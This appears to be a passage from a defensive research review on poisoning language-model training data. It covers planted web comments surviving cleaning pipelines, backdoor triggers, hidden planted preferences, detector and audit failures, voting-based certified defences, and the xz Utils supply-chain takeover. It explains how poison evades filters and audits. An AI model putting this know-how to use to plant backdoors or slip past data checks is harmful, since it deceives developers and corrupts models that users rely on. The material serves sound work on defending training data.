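On Wikipedia, too, the hardest changes to catch are those that look like normal contributions. *Editorial governance under pressure* (Formisano, Hine and colleagues, 2026) labelled more than 1,700 edits to the pages of US politicians from the 2024 election period. Only about 1% contained overt misinformation, and these more often involved biased language than a wrong fact. Editors dealt quickly with edits that a model rated high-risk, but other problematic text could stay up for a long time.

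An account with a good record may get less attention than an anonymous visitor. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* found that automatically flagging suspicious Wikipedia edits increased the chance of a revert more for registered editors than for unregistered ones. This is probably because patrollers were already watching unregistered editors closely, while registered editors' bad edits were easier to overlook. Scores based on an edit's content could therefore be especially useful against someone who has spent months building a respectable account.

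Patrollers can entirely miss coordinated editing by such accounts. Beutler Ink's *Is time running out for Wikipedia?*, a consultancy's blog post, describes edits that improved the image of a former British ambassador to the United States and played down an embarrassing friendship. Journalists at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism noticed the pattern and told Wikipedia's volunteers, who investigated and banned two accounts for undisclosed paid editing. The editors were presumably trying to influence readers rather than AI models, but a snapshot taken before the journalists noticed would have included their changes.

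Small language communities have fewer people to notice malicious changes. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, reported that in August 2025 a committee that enforces Wikimedia's code of conduct declared a "systemic failure" on the Uzbek Wikipedia. The ruling was about conduct and doesn't show that anyone tampered with articles to influence AI. But a waiting period helps little if the local editors can't or won't correct bad edits. For such languages, a developer may need to pay fluent readers to check a sample of the articles.

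The harm that subtle edits could do to a model is uncertain. Souly and colleagues planted their backdoor using documents with long stretches of gibberish, which patrollers would revert almost immediately. Nobody has shown that a few hundred small, believable changes to an encyclopedia would have a comparable effect. But Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could gradually introduce changes that seem valid to people and affect only what a model learns. Human reviewers would have no reason to revert those changes, however long the curator waited before taking a snapshot.

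## Do ordinary cleaning steps remove planted web text?

Ordinary cleaning removes most planted web text, but only because it removes most web text of every kind. It filters out pages that are unreadable, repetitive or in the wrong language, so it doesn't detect false claims that are well written.

### How a crawl becomes a corpus

The web portion of Dolma 3, the training corpus for Olmo 3, started as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Ettinger and colleagues reduced it to 9.7 billion using several steps that most developers apply in some form.

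The first step is text extraction. A crawl stores each page as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, and an extraction program keeps the main text and drops menus and other clutter. These programs differ a lot in what they keep. In *WCXB* (2026), a test of extraction programs, Resiliparse (which the Olmo team used) let through 22.8% of the unwanted text, compared with 6.6% for Trafilatura, another popular program. The choice of program also affects which pages survive the later steps. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) applied identical filters to the output of three programs. Only 39% of the surviving pages passed the filters with more than one program.

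Address blocklists remove pages from sites known for spam or adult content. In *CuraWeb* (2026), an English corpus built from twelve years of crawls, this step removed about 5.5% of the documents that reached it. Some developers also block known malicious sites, as *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes. Simple rules then discard pages that are too short, too long, full of symbols or very repetitive, and a language identifier drops pages in languages the developer doesn't want. In Dolma 3, the blocklist, rules and language check together removed 84.6% of the documents.

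The next step is deduplication. Exact copies made up 67% of what was left in Dolma 3, largely because Common Crawl visits the same pages repeatedly. The Olmo team removed these copies, as well as near-copies and long passages that recurred across pages.

In the last step, quality scoring, a classifier (a program that learns to sort text from examples) scores each page. The Olmo team's examples of good text were mostly explanations and chatbot conversations, and its bad examples came from ordinary web pages. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation, whether or not it is true.

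Of these steps, only blocking malicious sites has an obvious security purpose. *FLUX* (2026) notes that most pipelines for cleaning Common Crawl share a similar design, with rules meant to remove text that contains little information.

### The HALFLIFE estimate

HALFLIFE, an analysis by Graf and colleagues, estimates how often text that a stranger adds to someone else's web page would reach a training corpus. They searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for public comments. Working on their own copies of the pages, without posting anything on real websites, they replaced the comments with planted text averaging 37.5 words and ran the pages through Resiliparse and the Dolma 3 filters.

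| Step | Share that passed | Left from 10,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 340 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 244 |
| The page passes the blocklist and rules | 28.8% | 70 |
| The page passes the English check | 40.4% | 28 |
| The page passes quality scoring | 47.1% | 13 |

The three filters together kept 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or 5.5%, of the pages that reached them. The full calculation gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13% of crawled pages.

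The rules removed the most pages with comments, but there is no sign that they detected the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference the researchers do not consider meaningful. Pages with planted comments passed the rules and English check together 11.6% of the time, not far below the 15.4% for all documents in Dolma 3. The filters assess whole pages, and a short comment is usually a small part of one.

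Deduplication made no difference, probably because each comment appeared under a different article. The researchers tested only the removal of duplicate documents, so the Olmo team's extra step of removing long repeated passages might catch some planted text that the simulation missed.

### Why 0.13% is more than Wikipedia

Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 6.67 million of the 9.97 billion documents in the Dolma 3 pool, or 0.067%. Common Crawl supplies 97%. A tiny fraction of the crawl can contain more documents than all of Wikipedia's articles in the corpus, so protecting Wikipedia alone would leave attackers more room to plant text elsewhere.

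The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before cleaning, while the 0.067% is a share of the finished pool. Since cleaning removes most of the crawl, the pages with comments that survive would probably make up more than 0.13% of the finished pool. Both figures count documents, not tokens. The planted comments were only about 50 tokens long, and the average web document in Dolma 3 has about 840, so an attacker who reached 0.13% of pages would control a far smaller share of the tokens. The estimate therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.1% of tokens in the team's training experiments.

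The estimate is also closer to an upper bound than a forecast, because it assumes that an attacker could post on every page with comments. In a separate count, the same team found that only about 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account. Server-side spam protection, which the researchers couldn't detect in the crawled pages, would block some of those comments too.

Other pipelines could let more planted text through. A multilingual corpus has no English check, which would raise the estimate to about 0.33% if the other rates stayed the same. Graf and colleagues also warn that planted material could more easily become a large share of the available text in languages with less text online. Some developers are relaxing their filters to get more text. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC team dropped the traditional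 filtering rules for pages that a classifier had already selected, with no loss in model performance. In the HALFLIFE simulation, rules of this kind removed 71% of the pages that reached them.

Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in crawled pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because advertising networks fill them only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl doesn't do. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that text extraction doesn't read, and none of the text outside those frames came from an advertiser. These results cover only advertisements that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which are ordinary page text.

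### Material from tools already in use

Filters perform no better on material from real anti-AI tools. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 pieces of the text and code that Poison Fountain feeds to crawlers. They checked a sample of 322 by hand and found errors in 68%.

The team ran the code through the filters the StarCoder2 project used to prepare training data for its programming models. It passed 93.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary GitHub files (95.0%). The filters barely changed the share of faulty code among the samples checked by hand, which was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. This test assumes somebody uploads the code to a public repository, since StarCoder2 doesn't take code from web pages.

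The results for text varied by pipeline. The team rebuilt the cleaning steps of three public web corpora and compared Poison Fountain's text with unfiltered pages and with genuine technical documentation.

| Share that passed | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

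Poison Fountain's text passed two of the pipelines more often than the unfiltered crawl did, mainly because it is in English, while only 28.1% of the crawl sample was. A single formatting rule caused most of the removals, and it removed genuine documentation even more often. DCLM's pipeline also rejected 98.8% of the text already in FineWeb, so its low pass rate isn't evidence of good detection either. Used on its own, DCLM's quality classifier accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl.

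They also tested examples from three published poisoning attacks alongside their clean versions. The two versions' pass rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and the poisoned versions passed some filters more often.

Some of this material has already reached public data. Common Crawl archived 14 documents from Poison Fountain's feed in the first half of 2026, though nobody has shown that a developer trained on them. Two of the crawls used to build FineWeb captured 36 pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb that came from those crawls and found one of the pages. That 2.8% survival rate is close to the 3.0% their rebuilt pipeline predicted, which is weak evidence that simulations like HALFLIFE can be roughly right.

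### Machine rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this would also remove poison by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Garbled text survived in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetition in 1.0%, but claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. A good paraphrase should produce this pattern, since it keeps a text's meaning and discards its oddities.

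In another test, the planted text contained a trigger followed by a harmful answer. After rewriting, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents and the harmful content in 70%. Rewriting therefore looks more useful against backdoors that depend on an exact string than against propaganda.

Paraphrasing fine-tuning data can weaken planted behaviour without removing it. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on data containing five kinds of backdoor. Without any defence, triggered prompts produced harmful answers 74.6% of the time on average. Paraphrasing the data first reduced this to 41.0%. It fell to 30.7% when the rewriting model also saw similar harmless examples, a method that increased the total running time by 38.5% in one test. In *Phantom Transfer*, a planted effect survived even after another model had paraphrased every example.

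Rewriting an entire web corpus would take much more work than rewriting a small fine-tuning set. It would also make the writing more uniform. A model prompted to write like Wikipedia will replace slang and dialect with standard prose, and it may introduce errors in languages it handles poorly.

### What curators could change

The most direct response to planted comments is to drop comment sections during text extraction, and the tools already allow this. Resiliparse has a setting for whether comments count as main content. Trafilatura includes comments unless the user turns them off, and NVIDIA's data-cleaning toolkit keeps that default.

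Comments are hard to separate from discussions worth keeping. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted web pages into categories and had to merge comment sections with discussion forums because language models couldn't reliably tell them apart. Programs that extract text from web pages also do poorly on conversations. *AICC* (2025) reports that Resiliparse and Trafilatura scored 0.53 and 0.58 out of 1 for recovering the right text from forums and question-and-answer pages, compared with 0.77 for a newer program that uses a language model. A crude filter could therefore delete whole forums, which would remove useful training data. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture of pages that best prepared a model for a broad knowledge test, it contained extra question-and-answer forums. Forums and comments may also hold much of the everyday writing in languages with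 few books or newspapers online. A reasonable compromise would be to remove comments below articles, keep dedicated forums, and check samples in each language before applying the rule.

Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. This would keep older discussions, but it needs an earlier copy, which new pages don't have.

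A cap on the amount of text from each site would limit sources that publish in bulk, such as the Pravda network. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 documents and 14.7 million with fewer, so a cap of 1,000 documents would affect only about 0.1% of sites. But the cap would do little to limit comments planted across many sites, and the curator would have to recognise when one organisation runs several domains. It could also remove much of the text in a small language if most of it comes from one newspaper or forum, so the limit should depend on how much other text the language has.

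Developers already favour some sources in their training mixes. The Olmo team reduced web pages from 87% of its pool to 76% of the tokens in its final mix and tripled the amount of code, mostly to improve test scores. A curator could do the same for security by giving more weight to human-reviewed sources, although repeating a trusted source also repeats any poison in it. There isn't enough reviewed text to replace the web, since Wikipedia and Wikibooks contain only 3.7 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the Dolma 3 pool. Diluting the remaining web text may not help much against backdoors, because their success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data.

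Favouring reviewed sources would disadvantage smaller languages most. Even for Turkish, which has tens of millions of speakers, *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a corpus that relies heavily on web text from Common Crawl. Curators could lower the weight of unreviewed pages only in languages that have plenty of reviewed text.

The most ambitious proposal is to keep a factual claim only if independent sites agree on it. Counting copies won't work, because two thirds of the filtered pages in Dolma 3 were exact duplicates and propaganda networks republish the same stories on many sites. The curator would need to know who runs each site and where it got its information. Comparing claims with a trusted reference is easier in a narrow field. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) presents a program that checks a finished model's answers against a database of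 medical relationships. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, it caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. But nobody appears to have tested a similar check on a whole web corpus.

A strict agreement rule would also delete true information that only one site has published, such as local news, new research or an oral history in a minority language. A better rule would require agreement only for claims that could do serious harm if false, such as medical advice, and send unconfirmed claims of this kind to a reviewer who reads the language.

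## Can detectors find poisoned examples that look ordinary?

Detectors find most poisoned examples that share an obvious oddity, such as a strange trigger word, but they often miss examples that look ordinary. In a web-sized corpus, even a very accurate detector would flag about 40,000 harmless documents for every poisoned one. Developers can also audit the finished model, or train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their outputs by vote. But audits often miss backdoors, and voting is too slow and expensive for most chatbots.

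### What detectors assume

No detector can catch every kind of poison. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that a trigger is just another feature of the data, and that nothing in the data itself marks it as malicious. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection. Each altered picture was still a plausible, correctly labeled picture of a cat in a hat, but a model trained on the altered collection tended to classify other things as cats when a hat was added. Some triggers arise without an attacker. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball.

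A detector therefore has to assume something about how poison differs from clean data. Several of the methods below use a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes from an example on the way to its output. Similar examples tend to have similar representations.

| Method | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency test | Compares how often each word appears in the data and in a reference dataset | The poison repeats words that are otherwise rare |
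| Clustering | Sorts representations into groups and flags the smaller group | Poisoned examples form a group of their own |
| Spectral method | Flags examples that lie far out in the direction in which representations vary most | Poisoned examples share a strong feature |
| Isolation forest | Splits the data at random many times and flags examples that are soon alone | Poisoned examples are few and unlike the rest |
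| Language-model judge | Asks a language model whether examples look suspicious | The problem is visible in the text |
| Comparison with verified examples | Flags whatever resembles known poison more than known clean data | The known examples are typical of the rest |

A good detection method can become useless when its assumption is wrong. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi et al., 2026) tested clustering against four backdoors in an image classifier. Clustering cut one backdoor's success rate from 91% to 4%, but the other three still worked 89% to 94% of the time, almost as often as before.

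### The spectral score

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced the spectral method for image classifiers. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, then takes all the examples with the same label and calculates a score for each one:

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

R(xᵢ) is the model's representation of example xᵢ, R̄ is the average representation for that label, and v is the direction in which the representations vary most. If a trigger gives the poisoned examples a shared feature that the model relies on, they will lie together on one side of the average, and v will tend to point along the line between them and the clean examples, which gives the poisoned examples high scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model.

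The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with 5,000 training examples per label. With 250 poisoned images under one label, the model misclassified about 90% of the test images that contained the trigger. After the researchers filtered the data and retrained the model, its error rate on those images was typically within one percentage point of a clean model's. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same method to training data for code models.

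Rare poison is harder to find this way. Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the squared distance between the average poisoned and the average clean representation is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group and ε is the poisoned share. At a share of 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart for the guarantee to apply. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, the required distance is about 4,900σ. The method can succeed at smaller distances, but the guarantee is of little use for a web corpus.

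The defender also has to train a model on the poisoned data before looking for the poison, and has to guess how many poisoned examples there could be. Web text has no labels that divide it into small classes, so a curator would have to group the documents some other way.

### Searching from known examples

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, starts with a few examples that an expert has already checked. For CIFAR-10 they used two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones, 22 in all. A separate model, trained on a different image collection, measures how similar two images are. SAGE gives every remaining image a score from 0 to 1. The score is the share of the checked images that are poisoned, with each checked image weighted by its similarity to the one being scored. SAGE removes images that score 0.5 or more.

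The researchers tested SAGE against attacks that used 500 poisoned images to make a classifier mislabel one chosen picture. It found at least 480 of the 500 images on average and kept the attack success rate at or below 5%. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were harmless, but it removed no more than 2% of the dataset. It did less well against the four backdoors, which still worked 13% to 46% of the time. On a larger image collection, it found only about half of the poison.

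To use SAGE, someone must first find two poisoned examples, which is hard. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had subtle alterations and unchanged labels. Methods that need only clean examples avoid this problem but typically require 100 to 10,000 of them, and one such method did worse than guessing when just one of 100 supposedly clean images was poisoned. SAGE is probably most useful after an incident, when a curator has a few confirmed examples and wants to find the rest. The researchers did not test it on text or against an attacker trying to evade it.

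Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) designed *TraceGuard* for collections of captioned images, and it needs no verified examples. They reasoned that a small amount of poison works only if the poisoned examples all push the model the same way, which should leave a pattern across the dataset even if each example looks fine by itself. The program measures, for example, whether similar images have similar captions and whether the same phrase recurs. It ranks the examples in several ways and looks for those near the top of more than one ranking. Across 19 attack configurations, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones.

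These averages come from datasets with much more poison than a stranger could usually add to a public corpus. When the researchers varied the amount of poison in one attack, TraceGuard missed it at all four rates they tried below 5% of examples. It also discarded 5% to 10% of the data in poison-free collections from a single source, and 20% of the data in a poison-free collection from mixed sources. Most crowd-curated corpora come from mixed sources.

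Finding most of the poisoned examples doesn't always stop an attack, either. In one case TraceGuard removed 91% of them, and the attack worked as well as before.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will find about 248 of the 250 but also flag about 10 million harmless documents, so only about one flagged document in 40,000 will be poisoned.

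The general formula for the share of flags that are right is:

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the poisoned share of the corpus, s is the share of poisoned documents the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless documents it wrongly flags. When poison is this rare, the share of flags that are correct is very close to p·s/f. Halving the false-positive rate would double that share, while catching every poisoned document would barely change it.

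A curator can discard every flagged document with little loss, because ordinary cleaning already removes most of a crawl and this would remove only another 1%. Checking the flagged documents by hand is impractical, since at one minute each it would take one person about 83 years of full-time work.

Automatic removal would leave two or three poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create the gibberish backdoor. An attacker would have to plant about 25,000 documents to get 250 past this detector. Even a much less accurate detector could be worth running, as long as it catches the kind of poison in the data.

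However, anomaly detectors flag unusual text, so in a mostly English corpus the discarded 1% could include a disproportionate share of dialects, small languages and specialist writing. Li and colleagues warn that filters may change a dataset's composition by removing more from some sources than from others.

Another option is to run two detectors and act only on documents that both flag. If their mistakes were independent, the false positives would fall from 10 million to 100,000, and about one flag in 400 would be right. But two detectors that look for strange text will often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

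The same detector is much more practical for small fine-tuning sets. With 5,040 harmless examples and 100 poisoned ones, it would correctly flag 99 poisoned examples and wrongly flag about 50 harmless ones, and one person could check all the flagged examples in an afternoon.

### Tests on ordinary-looking poison

Real detectors did far worse on a fine-tuning set of exactly that size. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 mathematics questions and answers. The poison was meant to make the model reveal questions that other people had contributed. In one model, it raised the share of training questions that an outsider could recover almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.4%. The poisoned examples were well-written exchanges about mathematics, with no harmful or garbled text.

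The researchers rated the detectors by their F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, with recall R, the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. The best detector scored 0.378, with a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388. It missed about 61% of the poisoned examples, and about 63% of its flags were wrong. It did this well only when run on the answers alone, and it found no poisoned examples when run on the questions alone.

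A language model that judged each example's quality and safety scored only 0.024. Of the examples it flagged, 1.7% were poisoned, slightly less than the 2% that random guessing would give.

The researchers also helped the anomaly detectors by using knowledge a real defender wouldn't have. They knew that about 2% of the examples were poisoned, so they set the detectors to flag 2%. But they tested only one dataset and one kind of attack, and unlike the spectral method, none of the methods they tested examined the fine-tuned model's own representations.

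*Phantom Transfer* describes an attack that was even harder to detect. The researchers first tried a word-frequency test and a language-model judge on an older backdoor triggered by a made-up word, and each caught every poisoned example. They then tried both methods on their own poisoned fine-tuning data, which consisted of short, ordinary answers that gave a model a hidden preference for a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. Neither method caught more than 6% of these examples, about the same share as they wrongly flagged in clean data. The judge still caught no more than 6% when it was given a full description of the attack and its target.

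The attack survived eleven defences, although one of these was a control that removed 10% of the data at random. The others included paraphrasing, clustering, isolation forests and the spectral method. GPT-4.1 Mini named the planted target as its favourite in 36% to 78% of answers, depending on the target, and this range was the same after spectral filtering as after random removal. A classifier trained on samples of the poison, which a real defender is unlikely to have, stopped the attack for only one of the four targets.

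But every example in these datasets was poisoned, so methods that look for an unusual minority had no clean majority for comparison. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about how they would handle a few poisoned contributions in a large, clean corpus. The planted preference also depends on the percentage of examples that are poisoned, so a stranger who added a few hundred poisoned examples to a large dataset would probably achieve little. The attack is a more realistic danger for a developer who downloads an entire fine-tuning dataset from an unknown publisher.

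### Poison that is harmless on its own

A curator might train a small test model on each contributor's file and reject any file that changes the model's behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this test can fail, because poison that has almost no effect by itself can become a working backdoor when a developer adds clean data. In earlier studies, clean data weakened the poison, made little difference or confined the poison's effect to inputs with the trigger.

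In their main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model had written the lists after being told to answer in German, but they contained no German words. The trigger was the name Michael, which appeared in every poisoned prompt. After training on these examples alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Without the clean data, training for longer had no effect, and using 20 times as much poison produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

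The likely explanation is that the clean data provides a contrast. In the poisoned file, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German and mostly links it to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better predictor. Clarke and colleagues offer a simplified formula for the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1:

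L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to change. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

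The experiments mostly fit this picture. The backdoor disappeared when the researchers removed the names or replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions. It appeared only with about 500 or more poisoned examples. The effect was smaller for a more harmful behaviour, where the trigger raised the share of misaligned answers (roughly, malicious or unsafe ones) from 6.7% to 15.7%. The language models in the study had only 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested fine-tuning but not pretraining, so nobody knows whether the same thing happens when models are pretrained on web text.

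Still, testing a model trained on the whole mixture, and retesting after adding more data, is safer than relying on tests of individual files. Volunteer-made datasets may be especially exposed because contributors submit the same kind of material in the same format, which supplies the contrast. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing anything that identifies a source, such as a distinctive template, before combining the data, but they have not tested this.

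### Audits of the finished model

An audit looks for strange behaviour in the trained model, so it can work even when the data looks normal. *Phantom Transfer* asked its models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had another model judge whether anything seemed wrong. The judge flagged every evaluation of models with a plain hidden preference, but also 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over several steps, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

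Direct questioning did much worse when the preference appeared only in response to a trigger, which an auditor is unlikely to include by chance. The researchers suggest that future work compare a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning.

An auditor can also search for inputs that cause a sudden change in a model's output. But *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that models trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor, so finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data. The developer should usually fix the weakness anyway, since an attacker could exploit it even if it arose by accident.

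No audit can rule out every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can make a backdoored model that looks just like a clean one. But this result is about people who control training. Someone who only contributes data has much less control, so audits may still catch what they plant.

### Certified defences

A certified defence guarantees mathematically that a limited amount of poison can't change a particular answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this for classifiers by voting. The defender divides the training data into parts, trains one model on each part, and has all the models vote on every new input. A hash of each example determines which part it goes into, so adding a poisoned example changes only one part and can affect only one vote.

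Suppose 50 models vote, and the leading answer gets 35 votes, the runner-up 14 and a third answer 1. The worst an attacker can do is turn votes for the leader into votes for the runner-up, and each change narrows the gap by two. After ten changes the leader still wins 25 to 24, but an eleventh makes it lose 24 to 25. In general, a leading answer with n₁ votes against n₂ for the runner-up can withstand (n₁ − n₂)/2 changed votes, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

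This answer is therefore safe from any ten inserted examples but from only five altered ones, because altering an example amounts to removing one and adding another, which can affect two parts. *Run-Off Election* (2023) strengthens the guarantee by adding a second round, in which all the models choose between the top two answers.

The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, but it lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. On MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could protect at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, they could protect half against only nine. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features a model needs appear in only a few training examples. Dividing a text corpus would probably reduce accuracy most on rare facts and small languages.

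The number of parts is a serious problem for a large language model. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would require about 500 models, all of which would have to agree. If a developer divided Olmo 3's pretraining mix among them, each would get 12 billion tokens, which suits a model of only about 600 million parameters.

Voting is also harder to apply to text generation than to classification, because a language model chooses one token at a time and each token affects all the later ones. The models therefore have to vote on every token, and the guarantee for a sentence is only as strong as the weakest guarantee among its tokens.

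In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) used voting only for fine-tuning, to avoid the computation of pretraining. They trained 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to choose the right software tool for a request, giving each copy 100 of the 50,000 examples. For the typical request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the system choose a different tool. But answering took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

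The guarantees were much weaker for longer text. Simple voting among 20 models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human preferences, guaranteed that one poisoned example couldn't change the first six tokens or so, on average. Against nine poisoned examples, the guarantee covered less than one token. Ruling out a specific harmful response is easier than ruling out any change, and this narrower guarantee covered 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned example and 8 or 9 against nine. None of these guarantees covers poison in the pretraining data, because the voting models all start from the same pretrained model.

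Voting may protect a model better in practice than the guarantees suggest, because the guarantees assume a single bad example can completely control a model's vote. Ghitu and Wicker also tried a published attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, so every part probably contained some poison. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model but less than 6% of the time against 20 models voting. For now, voting is most practical with small fine-tuning sets and tasks with short answers, such as sorting messages into categories or choosing a tool.

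## What do attacks on open-source software show about contributed code?

Attackers have usually got malicious code into trusted software by earning a project's trust or by stealing the account of someone who already had it. Dataset curators can copy several defences that software projects use, such as protected publishing accounts and a second person's approval for every release. These would make it much harder for an insider or intruder to tamper with a finished dataset, but they offer less protection against malicious contributions from the strangers who write its contents.

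Public code matters to AI developers because models learn from it, and a few bad files may be enough to affect them. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article by the security company AISLE, cites a 2025 study that planted a backdoor in a code model with about 20 poisoned examples out of 450,000.

Developers also use public code to build their datasets. The programs that download images, extract text from web pages and remove duplicates are mostly open-source packages, and each relies on other packages. Someone who altered any of these packages could affect every document it processed. Hash checks are also vulnerable, because an altered program could report a match for data that had been changed.

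### How a helpful volunteer took over xz

xz Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 software packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, use it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, unpaid and largely alone.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reproduces the later messages from the project's mailing list. In April 2022 a stranger complained that Collin was taking too long over one of Tan's changes, although Collin had already accepted four others. A second stranger joined in. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby. The second stranger expressed sympathy and suggested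 that Collin hand the project to someone else. Many of the email addresses used in this campaign have never appeared elsewhere, even in leaked databases, so they were probably sham accounts.

The pressure worked, and by the end of 2022 Tan was receiving the project's bug reports and could change the code directly. Tan first published a release in March 2023 and took over the project's website in January 2024. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined 1,020 changes to the code and 307 mailing-list messages, and found that Tan mostly wrote code in 2022 and spent 2023 on chores such as translations and the systems that test and build the software. Volunteers rarely want to do this work, and it gave Tan control over how the project tested its code.

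In February 2024 Tan added a backdoor, which in ordinary software means a hidden way into a computer. Tan put part of it among the project's test files, which few people read closely. The code that activated it was only in the release, the package that Linux distributors download, and not in the public repository, where other programmers could see each change. This difference raised no suspicion because releases of this kind normally contain some extra files. On many Linux servers, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands without logging in.

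Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by chance. He noticed that remote logins were using more processing power than they should, traced the problem to xz and privately warned Debian on 28 March 2024. That was 33 days after the first malicious release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, and Przymus and Durieux believe Tan was aiming for a Red Hat release due at the end of April.

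Other people had seen symptoms earlier. On 4 March a memory-checking tool began reporting errors in xz on Red Hat's systems. Tan announced a misleading fix, then published a new version of the backdoor that no longer caused the errors. The attacker was also the maintainer, whom someone investigating a fault would naturally ask about it.

The project's governance had failed long before the malicious files existed, though better scanning might have caught them. Collin needed help, and Tan, the attacker, offered the most. As co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone's approval, as The Intercept (2024) points out. Stronger passwords would not have helped, because the attacker was "legitimately authorized to publish", according to a researcher quoted by Duo, a company that sells login security.

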